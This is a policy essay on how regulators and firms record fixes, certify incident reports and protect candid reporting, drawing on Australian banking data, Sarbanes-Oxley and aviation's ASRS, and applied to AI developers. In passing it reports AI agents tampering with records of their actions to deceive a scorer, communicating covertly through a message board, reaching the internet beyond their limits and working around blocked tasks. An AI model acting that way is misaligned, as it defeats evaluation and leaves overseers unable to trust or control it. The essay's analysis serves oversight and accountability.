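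Fixing a problem can destroy the evidence of it. When OpenAI rebuilt its package server in July, the rebuild removed the agents' first message board, but the company had already preserved the old server's storage. A rule should require companies to stop the activity first, then copy the affected systems, and only then rebuild.

Agents can also destroy evidence. In the Hugging Face case, the agents worked on altering the records of their actions to deceive the scorer. The federal guidance therefore recommends time-stamped, tamper-resistant logs that agents can't access. Records held by the website or company the agent interacted with are a useful check on the developer's records, because neither the agent nor the developer wrote them.

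## Records of what was fixed

After reporting a cause, a firm must also report what it did about the failure. ASIC's data dictionary separates three kinds of response. Rectification means fixing the root cause of a breach. Remediation means finding out how far the failure spread and returning customers, as closely as possible, to the position they would otherwise have been in. If that involves money, ASIC calls it compensation. Prevention means trying to stop the breach from happening again.

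A firm can complete any one of these without the others. Suppose the system error in ASIC's *RG 78* (2023) that overcharged 26 customers happened because somebody entered a wrong figure during a software update.

| What the firm does | Rectification | Remediation | Prevention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects the figure | Done | Not done: 26 customers are still out of pocket | Not done: the next update could introduce another wrong figure |
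| Refunds all 26 customers | Not done: the system will overcharge a 27th | Done for now | Not done |
| Starts checking fees after every future update | Not done | Not done | Done |

Whether a fix counts as rectification or prevention depends on which cause the firm recorded. If it had recorded the lack of any check after updates as the root cause, introducing that check would count as rectification. A firm that names a shallow cause therefore has less to rectify.

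The two Australian schemes classify staff training differently. ASIC counts it as a way to rectify a breach, while the banks' monitor counted it as a way to prevent another. ASIC's own categories also overlap. The five most common rectification methods in its 2023–24 figures include communication to customers (33 per cent of reports) and financial compensation (16 per cent), so a report marked "rectified" may describe a refund. Both methods sound more like remediation by ASIC's definitions.

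### Status, method, dates and money

Firms give a separate status for rectification, prevention and compensation. They choose methods from a list, give actual or expected completion dates, and state how many customers they have compensated so far and how much they have paid.

How complete compensation looks depends on the measure. For reports from 2023–24 that involved financial loss, ASIC found that firms had compensated all affected customers, or intended to, in about 98 per cent of cases. But by 30 June 2024 they had paid only A$92.1 million, or 32 per cent of the reported losses, and had reached 17 per cent of the customers who lost money. The 98 per cent figure includes cases where firms only intended to pay, and it counts a A$50 loss the same as a A$5 million one. Compensation that took more than a year, or that firms expected to take that long, made up 6 per cent of cases but 27 per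 cent of the amount paid.

Dividing the amount paid by the amount lost doesn't give a reliable completion rate either. ASIC notes that payments can include goodwill money, that a third party may be responsible for compensating customers, and that firms sometimes give very small sums to charity. Firms differ in how they record these cases.

The loss figure also changes. A year of updates raised the total for 2022–23 by 40 per cent, so if firms had repaid the full first estimate and closed their remediation in good faith, they would still have owed customers nearly 30 per cent of the revised total.

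Firms routinely revise their reports. They filed 7,368 updates in 2025–26, just over half of them to reports from earlier years. But a firm can use the portal's update function only until the event is marked "complete". After that, it has to email ASIC to ask for a correction. This keeps finished records stable, but closes them at about the time evidence of whether the fix worked would start to arrive.

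### What the 39 per cent means

The Banking Code Compliance Monitoring Committee's *Monitoring Compliance with the Code of Banking Practice* states that banks took corrective action "to address customers individual issues" for only 39 per cent of breaches in 2017–18. This is the best-known figure on how banks correct their breaches, but it is easy to misread because it leaves out preventive action, which the committee's full results show banks had also taken for 76 per cent of breaches.

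| What banks had done | Share of 7,477 breaches |
|---|---|
| Acted to prevent a recurrence only | 43% |
| Both prevention and help for the customer | 33% |
| Investigation still going | 18% |
| Helped the customer only | 6% |

Banks had therefore acted on roughly four-fifths of the breaches, but they usually worked on preventing another breach before addressing the effect on customers. The large bank behind most of these breaches lowered the overall share of cases in which that effect had been addressed. It had addressed the effect on customers in 31 per cent of its cases, compared with 53 per cent at the other banks combined. Some breaches also need no remedy because they harm nobody, but the published figures don't show how many.

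The committee also found that, in areas such as lending, banks mostly compensated customers only after ASIC or an external dispute body had directed them to. Over three years, one bank sent a misleading letter to about 75,000 customers whose requests for hardship help it had approved, telling them that it might still take legal action or list them as being in default. The bank acknowledged the breach and withdrew the letter, but the committee's account does not mention any attempt to contact the people who had received it.

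### Training as the usual fix

Staff training was the most common rectification method in ASIC's 2023–24 data, at 41 per cent of reports. Banks relied on it even more heavily in 2017–18, when they responded to 5,326 breaches with training, coaching or feedback, to 271 with better processes and to 92 with a system fix.

These numbers are to be expected if banks were right to blame staff error for most breaches. If they were wrong, they trained staff to work around faults that remained in place. An earlier inquiry by the same committee suggests that this happened at least some of the time. Banks told that inquiry that 75 per cent of breaches had a secondary cause, most commonly a deficient process, which training can't fix, or a process that staff had not followed, which it may. Yet when banks took corrective action, they gave staff further training in 48 per cent of cases, used performance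 management or discipline in 18 per cent, and improved processes, systems or controls in only 6 per cent.

The chair of the Banking Code Compliance Committee also said in February 2026 that training is often an important response but that strengthening systems and controls is "critical". In its next set of results, the committee told banks to consider whether better system prompts, workflow controls or process design would reduce the risk of repeated breaches, The Adviser reported.

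### Why "completed" is weak evidence

By June 2024, firms had marked the breach as fully rectified in 84 per cent of the reports they filed in 2023–24. ASIC does not check these answers against firms' actual progress, and the recorded dates give some reason to doubt them. In 3,957 reports, or 36 per cent of those with a rectification time, the firm recorded that it had rectified the breach before it began to investigate, and so apparently before it had looked for the root cause.

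Many of these cases have an innocent explanation. An employee who quotes the wrong fee may notice at once and call the customer back, and the compliance team may open its investigation a week later. The call would correct the mistake but not its cause. ASIC found that firms often fixed staff errors on the same day or before any investigation, while system deficiencies took a median of 29.5 days to fix.

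In another 2 per cent of reports, firms said they did not intend to rectify the breach. Many of these firms described steps they had taken, so they had ticked the wrong box. Others explained that they no longer sold the product or no longer employed the person responsible. An employee's departure rectifies a breach only if that employee was the root cause.

When a fault is simple, recording the fix as "completed" can be nearly enough. If a firm corrects a fee in its system, the next bill will show whether the correction worked. "Completed" is much less informative for training, because it shows only that people attended.

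Direct debits show how much a completed action and its result can differ. In early 2017 the banks' monitor sent mystery shoppers to ask how to cancel a direct debit, and bank staff gave advice that complied with the code in only 46 per cent of contacts. The monitor recommended more frequent training, clearer websites and internal mystery shopping, among other measures. When it repeated the exercise in March 2018, the share had risen to 56 per cent, with call centres at 75 per cent and branches at 45 per cent. A bank that had trained all its branch staff between the two exercises could truthfully have recorded that action as complete. The banks' own compliance statements for 2017–18 gave details of only 50 direct debit breaches, so their readers would not have expected such poor results.

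### Better evidence that a fix worked

A record would be more convincing if it linked each fix to a cause the firm had already recorded. If a bank lists an unclear screen, missing training and a rushed deadline as causes, but its only fix is training, a reader can see that two causes remain.

The firm should also state beforehand how it will test the fix and what result would count as success. For example, a bank that redesigns its loan screen could commit to sampling 300 applications three months later and calling the fix a failure if staff skipped the expenses check in more than three of them. Otherwise, almost any improvement can look like success. Firms tend to act after an unusually bad period, and the next period will often be better even if the fix did nothing.

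Then the firm needs to check whether the failure has come back, after a period that depends on how often it used to happen. If a failure occurred at random about once a month, then even if the fix did nothing, there is a 37 per cent chance of a month without a failure and a 5 per cent chance of three in a row. For a failure that occurred once a year, the equivalent wait is three years, so testing the fix directly is usually more practical. This check also assumes that the firm handles as much business as before and looks for failures just as hard.

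ASIC's closest substitute is to ask firms whether similar reportable situations have occurred before. Firms judge for themselves what counts as similar and how far back to look. They should consider the root cause, among other factors, so a firm that attributes a second failure to a different cause has a reason to answer "no".

A regulator could reasonably limit these requirements to serious or repeated failures. Firms might choose easy tests, but the regulator could at least see the pass mark and object to it.

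### Testing fixes to AI systems

AI developers can confuse the three kinds of response as easily as banks can. Retraining a model that sent the police a false tip might rectify the cause, but the police still need to know that the tip was false. Remediation after an AI incident will often involve no money. It might mean withdrawing false applications, deleting copied code or warning a company that an agent has its passwords. A form should therefore have fields for whom the developer contacted and when, as well as any money it paid.

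The usual technical fixes need different tests.

| Fix | What "completed" shows | Repeat test | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed permissions | Somebody changed a setting | Rerun the original task, count attempts as well as successes, and try other routes | When the agent gets new tools, accounts or network access |
| New monitoring | The monitor is switched on | Mix known failures with ordinary activity and measure how many lead staff to step in | When the model or the type of task changes |
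| Retraining | A new version exists | Compare the old and new versions on similar tasks that were not part of the training | With every later version |
| Withdrawal | Customers can no longer select the model | Look for copies still in use, and give the replacement the same tasks | When the replacement changes |

The test of a fix has to check whether the behaviour can still happen by any means, not only the means used last time. After OpenAI removed its agents' shared login credential, a test would have confirmed that they could no longer use it, but they could probably still have left one another messages.

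New monitoring is better classed as prevention than as rectification, because it doesn't change the model's behaviour. A test of the monitoring should continue until a person acts on the alert. A test that ended with the alert would have counted OpenAI's unheeded warning in June 2026 as a success.

When the fix is retraining, the developer should set the number of test runs in advance. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a failure now occurs in fewer than 1 per cent of runs, it needs about 300 runs with no failures. If the true rate were still 1 per cent, it would get a clean result by luck about one time in twenty. A developer that tested ten useless changes this way would have roughly a 40 per cent chance of at least one clean result and could report only that one, so the record should include every attempt.

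Withdrawing an AI system is the fastest way to stop the harm, but it provides the least information about the cause. Financial firms gave a similar answer when they said they no longer sold the product. Withdrawing an open-weight model may not stop the harm, because people who have already downloaded the model can keep running it.

### When a new version undoes the fix

A fix to one AI model may not carry over to the next, because developers replace their models every few months and may have started training the next one before anyone understood what was wrong with the last. By contrast, a fee that a bank has corrected normally stays corrected until somebody changes it.

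In 2026, OpenAI's models had a harmless fault: they had developed a habit of mentioning goblins and other creatures. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reports that a reward signal, meant to mark good answers during training, had accidentally favoured creature metaphors. The "Nerdy" personality setting produced 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions. A feedback loop in training then spread the habit to other settings.

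OpenAI retired the "Nerdy" personality in March, removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Goblin mentions in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after the retirement. But GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause, according to the company's *Where the goblins came from*, and mentions increased again even though that model never had the personality. As a workaround, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention such creatures unless they were relevant.

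A fix record written in late March could have marked the fix "completed" and cited a measured fall as evidence. That would have been accurate for GPT-5.4 but not for GPT-5.5, for which retiring the personality was irrelevant and the reward was corrected too late. The Codex instruction suppresses the goblin habit in one product without removing it from the model. A tendency to look for ways around blocked tasks could pass from one model to the next in the same way, with more serious consequences.

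The record should give a status for each model that was in use or in training when the developer found the cause. Besides "completed", the options should include "reopened", meaning that the failure has returned, and "superseded", meaning that the developer has replaced the part it fixed, so the old test result no longer applies. Software engineers already keep a test for each serious bug they fix and run it on every new release. AI developers could do the same with past incidents, but they would need to vary the tasks, or a model might learn to pass the old test.

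## Certification by senior officers

A regulator can verify only a fraction of the counts, causes and fixes that firms report. It can make the rest more trustworthy by requiring a senior officer to certify them. A certificate names a person who must answer for the report, states what that person claims to know, and exposes them to a penalty if the claim is false.

The value of an executive's certification depends on its wording. A certification that a company had 12 incidents is false if it had 13, whether or not the executive knew about the other one. If the executive certifies only that they know of 12, the statement is false only if they knew of another, so a company where news of incidents reaches executives slowly can truthfully certify a number that is far too low.

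### Four designs

The best-known certificates come from sections 302 and 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. New York's cybersecurity rule, as amended by the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), requires a certificate from banks, insurers and other financial firms. US employers certify a yearly summary of workplace injuries, and Australian lenders and mortgage brokers lodge an annual compliance certificate with ASIC.

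| Certificate | What the officer states | Who signs | Basis | Penalty for falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 302 | The company's annual or quarterly report contains no material misstatement, and the officer has evaluated the controls behind it | Chief executive and chief financial officer | The officer's own knowledge and the evaluation | Mainly civil action by the stock market regulator, the SEC |
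| Sarbanes-Oxley, section 906 | The report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances | Same | Statement is unqualified, but the crime requires knowledge | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison; $5 million and 20 years if wilful |
| New York cybersecurity rule | The firm materially complied last year, or did not | Highest-ranking executive and chief information security officer | Data and documents that demonstrate compliance | The department's general powers, mainly fines on the firm |
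| US workplace injury summary | The summary is correct and complete | Owner, corporate officer, top official on site or that official's superior | Reasonable belief, from knowing how the firm records injuries | Up to $10,000 and six months in prison if knowing |
| Australian credit licence | The licensee's compliance with its obligations | Typically a director or company secretary | The licensee's own assessment | Offence to mislead ASIC knowingly |

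The wording of section 906 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act is stricter than that of section 302 because it omits the qualifier "based on my knowledge". This makes little difference in a criminal trial, where prosecutors must prove that the officer knew the report was wrong. Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, a hospital company, was the first chief executive to be charged under the act. A jury acquitted him in 2005, although five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over the fraud.

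New York's rule is unusual in giving an officer a truthful statement to sign when the firm has fallen short. Before the 2023 amendment, a firm that had found any lapse could not certify compliance, even if the lapse was minor or quickly fixed, according to JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* Now a firm can certify "material" compliance or file an acknowledgement of non-compliance. The acknowledgement lists the sections the firm did not comply with, the extent of the non-compliance, and a timetable for the remaining work. A certificate of compliance must rest on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance, according to Big I New York, an insurance agents' association, so an examiner can ask to see those records.

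The department has punished firms for false certificates. In 2021 it fined National Securities Corporation $3 million, partly because the firm had certified compliance for 2019 without fully introducing multi-factor authentication. The firm paid the fine, while the person who had signed the certificate presumably suffered mainly embarrassment.

Of these models, the workplace injury summary is the closest to an incident count. The *Annual summary* rule from OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, requires an executive to have examined the injury log and to reasonably believe that the summary is correct and complete. That belief must be based on knowing how injuries are recorded, but the executive doesn't need to know about every injury. According to Fisher Phillips' *Reminder*, human resources managers and safety directors normally cannot sign because the agency wants "senior management accountability".

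Even so, the logs are often wrong. In *Under-recording of Work-Related Injuries and Illnesses*, Fagan and Hodgson (2017) report that federal inspectors found record-keeping violations at close to half of the workplaces they visited in a special programme. The programme targeted workplaces in dangerous industries that reported suspiciously low injury rates, so the share elsewhere is probably lower.

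Australia's certificate appears to be the least informative. Every credit licensee has to lodge one each year, but ASIC says only 3 per cent reported a breach in 2023–24. The others' general assurances of compliance don't help ASIC tell those that had nothing serious to report from those that didn't look for breaches.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Some of the earliest evidence on certification comes from an SEC order of June 2002, about a month before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act became law. The order required the heads of 947 large companies to swear, in most cases by 14 August, that their recent accounts were accurate. If investors thought the oath made accounts more believable, share prices should have reacted.

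Studies disagree on whether investors responded when senior officers certified their companies' accounts under oath. *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2006) found that shares in certifying companies rose and the gap between buying and selling prices narrowed, a sign that investors were less worried about hidden information. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found no detectable reaction. Hirtle (2006) studied only bank holding companies, whose accounts are hard for outsiders to assess, and found a positive response. That would make sense if an oath matters more when investors can check less, but share prices reflect what investors believed, not whether the accounts improved.

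Lobo and Zhou (2006), in *Did Conservatism in Financial Reporting Increase after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act?*, compared companies' accounts before and after certification began in 2002. They found that companies became more cautious, making fewer accounting choices that raised profits and recording losses sooner than gains.

In *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, Cohen, Dey and Lys (2008) found that managers increasingly used accounting estimates to make profits look better from 1987 until the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, and did so less afterwards. But after the act they made more use of real business decisions, such as cutting research spending, to reach profit targets. An AI developer under pressure to certify a low incident count could similarly stop running the tests that find incidents.

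These before-and-after comparisons cannot isolate the effect of the signature, because the act also changed how companies chose and paid auditors, and executives had just watched Enron collapse. *The Effect of SOX Section 404* (Iliev, 2010) used a better design, comparing small companies just above and just below a $75 million threshold. Those above it had to assess their financial controls and have an auditor test the assessment. These requirements made reported earnings more cautious and raised audit fees, but a signature without documented controls and an outside check might have had much less effect.

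In *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, Rice and Weber (2012) studied companies that had to correct earlier accounts because of weak controls. Only a minority had disclosed the weaknesses when they originally reported, even though their officers were signing certificates every quarter. The officers may not have known about the weaknesses, but that is no more reassuring to someone relying on the certificate.

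### The signature experiments

If signing made people more honest by itself, certification would be useful even without much enforcement. *Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) appeared to show that people report more honestly if they sign a form before filling it in rather than afterwards. In one laboratory experiment, participants reported their own scores on a puzzle for money. Of those who signed first, 37 per cent exaggerated, compared with 79 per cent of those who signed at the end. In a field experiment with a car insurer, customers who signed first reported driving about 10 per cent more miles, although higher mileage could raise their premiums.

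*Signing at the Beginning versus at the End Does Not Decrease Dishonesty*, published in 2020 by the five original researchers and two others, reported five new experiments with 4,559 people and a close repeat of the laboratory study with 1,235, and found no benefit from signing first. In August 2021 the research blog Data Colada presented strong evidence that the insurance data had been fabricated. The reported mileages were spread almost evenly from zero to 50,000, with none higher, whereas real drivers' mileages cluster around typical distances. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the next month, and in 2023 Data Colada presented evidence of tampering in the laboratory study too.

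These experiments mainly tested where people sign, so they reveal little about whether requiring a signature helps. *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* (Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues, 2017) reports a more relevant trial in Guatemala, which showed taxpayers short messages just before they filed online. One version asked for a declaration of honesty. Although the trial included more than 600,000 taxpayers, neither the declaration nor the other messages had a detectable effect on the tax they declared. An executive with a lawyer and a possible prison sentence may take a declaration more seriously than a taxpayer clicking through a pop-up window, but probably because of the threat of punishment.

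### What an officer can know

Certifying that a company followed its process is quite different from certifying that its count is complete or that a cause is correct.

An officer can check directly whether the company followed its process. This means checking whether the register exists and whether somebody reviewed it each month, and an assistant can pull the records in an afternoon. Certifying that the company followed its process establishes little, however, because the process itself may be bad.

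No officer can know that a count of incidents is complete. If an Anthropic executive had certified the company's incidents for the period to 31 August 2026, the certificate would have omitted the false police tip and the visa applications, even though the executive was acting in good faith. The tip was six weeks old by then and some of the applications were older, but nobody at the company had discovered any of them.

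The officer can know how thoroughly the company searched for unlogged incidents. If staff checked 3,000 randomly chosen agent runs and found no unlogged incidents, and would have recognised any that were there, the company could say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than about one run in 1,000 contained one. In a period with a million runs, up to about 1,000 runs could still contain unlogged incidents. An officer can honestly certify the search and its result, and a regulator can use them to calculate how many incidents might be missing.

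Causes are even harder to certify. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach changed substantially between July and August 2026, after weeks of work by people who had the models and the logs. An officer who had certified the first explanation would have had a personal reason to defend it. The officer could instead certify that named investigators reached a finding, that the report states how confident they are, and that the company has kept the evidence.

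### Attention, lawyers and sub-certificates

The best argument for certification is that it can lead a company to spend more on its controls before anybody signs. A compliance manager who wants three more people to review agent logs usually competes with teams that bring in revenue. That manager has a stronger case if the chief executive must soon sign a statement about those reviews. The increase in audit fees that Iliev found suggests that companies spend more when they have to vouch for their controls, though some of that money presumably went to paperwork.

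Requiring a senior officer to certify an incident report gives the company's lawyers a reason to rewrite it. "The model behaved unexpectedly" is safer for the officer who signs than "we ran the test without our usual monitoring", even if both are true. Caution in accounting usually means reporting lower profits, but in incident reporting it can mean filing every trivial event, admitting as little as possible, or both.

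Chief executives of large companies cannot check most of what they certify, so they ask division heads to certify their own parts, and the division heads ask the managers below them. These sub-certificates can be useful because the people signing them might know whether they are true. A chief executive may feel safer with 20 signatures than with one, but each added certificate makes it more likely that at least one is wrong. If 20 managers each have a 95 per cent chance of being right about their own unit, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 20 are right is 36 per cent.

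### What the AI laws require

None of the three state AI laws requires an officer to sign an incident report, and neither do the EU's Article 73 and code of practice. New York comes closest, since anyone registering a large developer on the state's portal must confirm that they are authorised to act for the company, according to the National Law Review. That confirmation doesn't cover the accuracy of what they file.

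The states rely instead on a ban on false statements. The California Legislature prohibits every frontier developer from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their published safety framework. The ban does not cover good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use nearly identical wording.

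The exception requires a statement to be reasonable as well as made in good faith. A developer that sincerely blames a user for an incident without opening the logs may have made an unreasonable statement. This standard is stricter than that of the Sarbanes-Oxley crime, which requires knowledge, but violating it carries only a civil penalty, and only for large developers.

It is less clear that the ban covers incident reports. A developer that gives the wrong date for a loss of control that injured one worker has probably not made a statement about catastrophic risk, although a state could argue that a report with a false date is not the "compliant document" that the law requires the developer to send. According to the National Law Review, an earlier version of New York's law avoided this problem by banning knowingly false statements and omissions in any document produced under the act. The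 final version no longer requires that the developer know a statement is false, but it covers fewer subjects.

The EU AI Act allows fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that companies give in answer to an authority's request. A fine for a misleading report that a developer sent without such a request might have to be based on a breach of the reporting duty itself.

New York could probably move towards certification without waiting for another state to try it. The office that runs the RAISE Act is part of the department that already makes chief executives sign cybersecurity certificates. The office also decides the form and contents of the disclosure statement that large developers must renew every two years, and false information in that statement can cost a developer $1,000 a day. The statement mainly covers ownership and contacts, so the office would still need to make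 a rule adding a certificate about incidents.

### The Illinois audit

Illinois requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, rather than relying on an executive's signature. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer qualifies as large, whichever is later. California and New York have no equivalent, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that earlier drafts of New York's act included a third-party audit, but the final version dropped it.

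The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and can restrict notes and copies. In a signed report, the lead auditor describes any material deviations from the requirements and assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the developer has given senior staff real authority over them. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

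The required audit covers compliance with "this Section", which contains the rules on safety frameworks and transparency reports. The duty to report incidents is in a different section, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether a developer reported all of its critical safety incidents. A summary in the National Law Review describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the act.

The auditor can still check part of incident reporting indirectly, because a framework must describe how the developer identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must follow it. If the framework commits the developer to a monthly review of agent logs, the auditor can ask for the reviews. The act's drafters may have intended audits to cover incident reporting directly, because a federal rule can replace the Illinois one only if it also requires audits of incident reporting.

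Accounting research supports outside checks. Bedard and Graham (2011), in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, examined audit records and found that auditors, not the companies, had detected about three-quarters of the control problems that companies had not yet fixed. AI auditors are few and will lack accounting's long-established standards, so the first Illinois audits may not do as well.

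### A certificate an officer could sign

The certificate below asks an officer to vouch only for things they could verify. It would accompany a yearly or half-yearly summary of incidents.

> I am the chief executive of (company), and this certificate covers (dates). The company kept a register of incidents and near misses throughout the period, except for (gaps). I have read the procedure for finding and recording them. Our usual monitoring did not cover these models, tests or uses: (list). Staff independent of the teams concerned searched (number) randomly selected agent runs for unrecorded events and found (number), which are now in the register. I asked the heads of research, security and safety in writing whether they knew of anything missing, and their answers are attached. The totals in this summary match the register on (date), and I know of no reportable event missing from those totals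 except (list). Each stated cause is the finding of the investigators named beside it, and we have kept their evidence. I do not certify that the causes are correct. We did not meet these reporting requirements: (list, with dates for putting them right).

The head of safety should sign as well, as the security chief does under New York's rule, because that person is more likely to notice a wrong answer. Either signer should face a penalty for making a statement they knew was false, or for signing without making the checks the statement describes. They should not be penalized just because an incident came to light later, since that would give them a reason not to look for incidents.

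The second statement might have mattered most at OpenAI, which ran its hacking evaluations without the monitors that read models' reasoning. If the chief executive had been due to sign a list of unmonitored tests, somebody would have had to compile it, and the chief executive could have asked why the hacking tests were on it. The fourth statement would have meant putting a direct question to the teams that saw agents reach the internet in May. A certificate due in December would have come too late in both cases, which is an argument for requiring one every quarter.

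The certificate should stay separate from the first report of an incident, which is due within 72 hours. If a chief executive had to sign that report, they would probably want lawyers to read the draft first, and the regulator would get the report later and with less information in it.

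## Candour, confidentiality and outside checks

Lawyers have good reason to read an incident report before a developer files it. A frank report may set out what failed, when the developer found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. As Hoefer points out, these details would help anyone trying to prevent the next incident, but they could help a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor just as much. A competitor could use them to fix the same fault in its own models and to win over the developer's worried customers.

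Candour therefore mostly benefits other people, while nearly all of its drawbacks fall on the firm. OpenAI identified itself as the source of the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, and California's attorney general sued it in November. CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* names two federal bodies that could also act on a developer's admissions: the Federal Trade Commission, if the company misrepresented the safety of its systems, and the Justice Department, if the company recklessly or knowingly allowed a model to commit a crime.

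### When silence is cheaper

Consider a developer that cares only about money and has just discovered an incident that nobody outside knows about. Reporting saves it money only if:

*cost of reporting < chance that the incident comes to light anyway × (cost of the claims that follow + penalty for silence)*

Suppose a frank report would lead to $5 million in claims, and the same claims would follow if somebody else revealed the incident. The penalty for silence is $1 million, the most California can charge for one violation. A company that stays silent would then pay $6 million if exposed, so reporting is cheaper on average only if the chance of exposure is above five in six. The table shows how that threshold changes if confidentiality cuts the cost of a report to $2 million, or if the penalty rises to $20 million. All the figures except California's penalty are invented.

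| | Cost of reporting | Cost if the incident comes to light | Reporting is cheaper if the chance of exposure is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection, $1 million penalty | $5 million | $6 million | 83% |
| Confidential report | $2 million | $6 million | 33% |
| $20 million penalty | $5 million | $25 million | 20% |
| Both | $2 million | $25 million | 8% |

Confidentiality and limited immunity make reporting an incident less risky for a company, and penalties for not reporting give it another reason to come forward. Whistleblower protection makes a concealed incident more likely to be exposed, because employees are more willing to speak up if the company can't fire them for it. Executives also have consciences and care about their reputations, so many will report even when silence would be less risky for the company.

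However, penalties for failing to report do little to make reports candid. A developer can meet its deadline with a report that gives the cause as "unexpected model behaviour", which discloses almost nothing.

Wei and Heim write that people and companies commonly give legal uncertainty and fear of liability as main reasons for not reporting incidents. In a survey they cite, 72 per cent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law protected the reports from discovery in court, though their answers may not match what they would do. Firms that fear a lawsuit may also deliberately keep fewer records. This can do more damage than not filing a report, because the firm itself may then be unable to work out what happened.

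### How aviation protects people who report

In American aviation, people can send reports to an agency that has no power to punish them. NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry. The crash of TWA Flight 514 prompted the system's creation, according to NASA (2021). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others have sent it more than two million reports since 1975. Wei and Heim call it the gold standard for voluntary reporting to a body other than the regulator.

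Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and descends too low, but no harm results. The pilot sends a report to NASA, where analysts, many of them retired pilots and controllers, remove the names of people and companies and code the report. Researchers can then read the pilot's own narrative in NASA's *ASRS Database Online*. According to a comparison of reporting schemes by the software company TinyFish, NASA returns the identifying part of the form to the pilot and doesn't keep it.

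Under the FAA's *Business Rules*, the agency does not use these reports in enforcement. It may still learn about the descent in some other way, such as from radar, and find that the pilot broke the rules. But it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if the case meets four conditions, which the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program (ASRP) for UAS* sets out for drone operators:

- The violation was inadvertent.
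- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a sign that the person is unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation in an enforcement case during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

Confidentiality has limits too. NASA passes on reports of crimes with the names attached. *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting*, ASRS's own defence of its methods, explains that voluntary schemes usually have to exclude crimes and intentional unsafe acts, and that ASRS also excludes accidents. The protection mainly covers honest mistakes that hurt nobody, which a regulator is otherwise least likely to hear about.

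The drawback is that the reports cannot support reliable statistics. NASA does not verify them, and the FAA warns against using them to determine trends or how common a problem is, because many people never report, and awareness of the system and motivation to use it vary across the industry. The reports are much more useful for identifying hazards, since a single good account can be enough to show that one exists.

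### Whether a safe harbour would work for AI

Aviation's success has been hard to copy. The US rail regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim found that only 23 of 800 railroad companies took part. Some later withdrew because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers, who compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical data, would be more willing to take part. Labour unions also help to run another of aviation's voluntary programmes, and the AI industry has almost no unions.

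ASRS reports also come from individuals, not businesses, as NASA has told the government. A pilot who reports a mistake is protecting one licence, whereas a safe harbour for AI developers (a rule that spares a firm some penalties if it meets set conditions) would protect the companies the public most wants to hold to account.

The FAA's conditions would give mixed results for the incidents of 2026. Anthropic's false police tip fits them fairly well. It seems to have been inadvertent, it did little harm, and Anthropic told the police nine days after discovering it. But the ten-day reporting period can also start when somebody *should* have known, and Anthropic took 72 days to notice. The Hugging Face breach would probably not be protected, because it harmed another company and so looks more like an accident. The condition requiring a clean record for the previous five years would work worst.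 A careful pilot can easily meet it, but a company that runs many thousands of agents might not, so the largest developers could soon lose the protection.

GovAI recommends pilot safe harbours to encourage candid, early reporting. The best argument for them is that the state gives up little, because without the report it would often not have known about the incident and could not have collected the fine it waives. In return, it learns about a fault that other developers may share.

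A safe harbour could let a developer run risky tests without penalty as long as it reported every escape promptly. The FAA has observed a mild version of this. It notes that people who broke a rule may report to minimise their culpability, though it thinks this is becoming less common. A narrow safe harbour would waive only the state's penalties, leave victims free to sue, and lapse if the developer left out facts it knew.

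*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the think tank IAPS, suggests another option: developers would pay a deposit before joining a reporting scheme and get it back in stages if they took part in good faith. This rewards reporting without excusing the reported failure, but somebody has to judge good faith, which is difficult without checking the reports.

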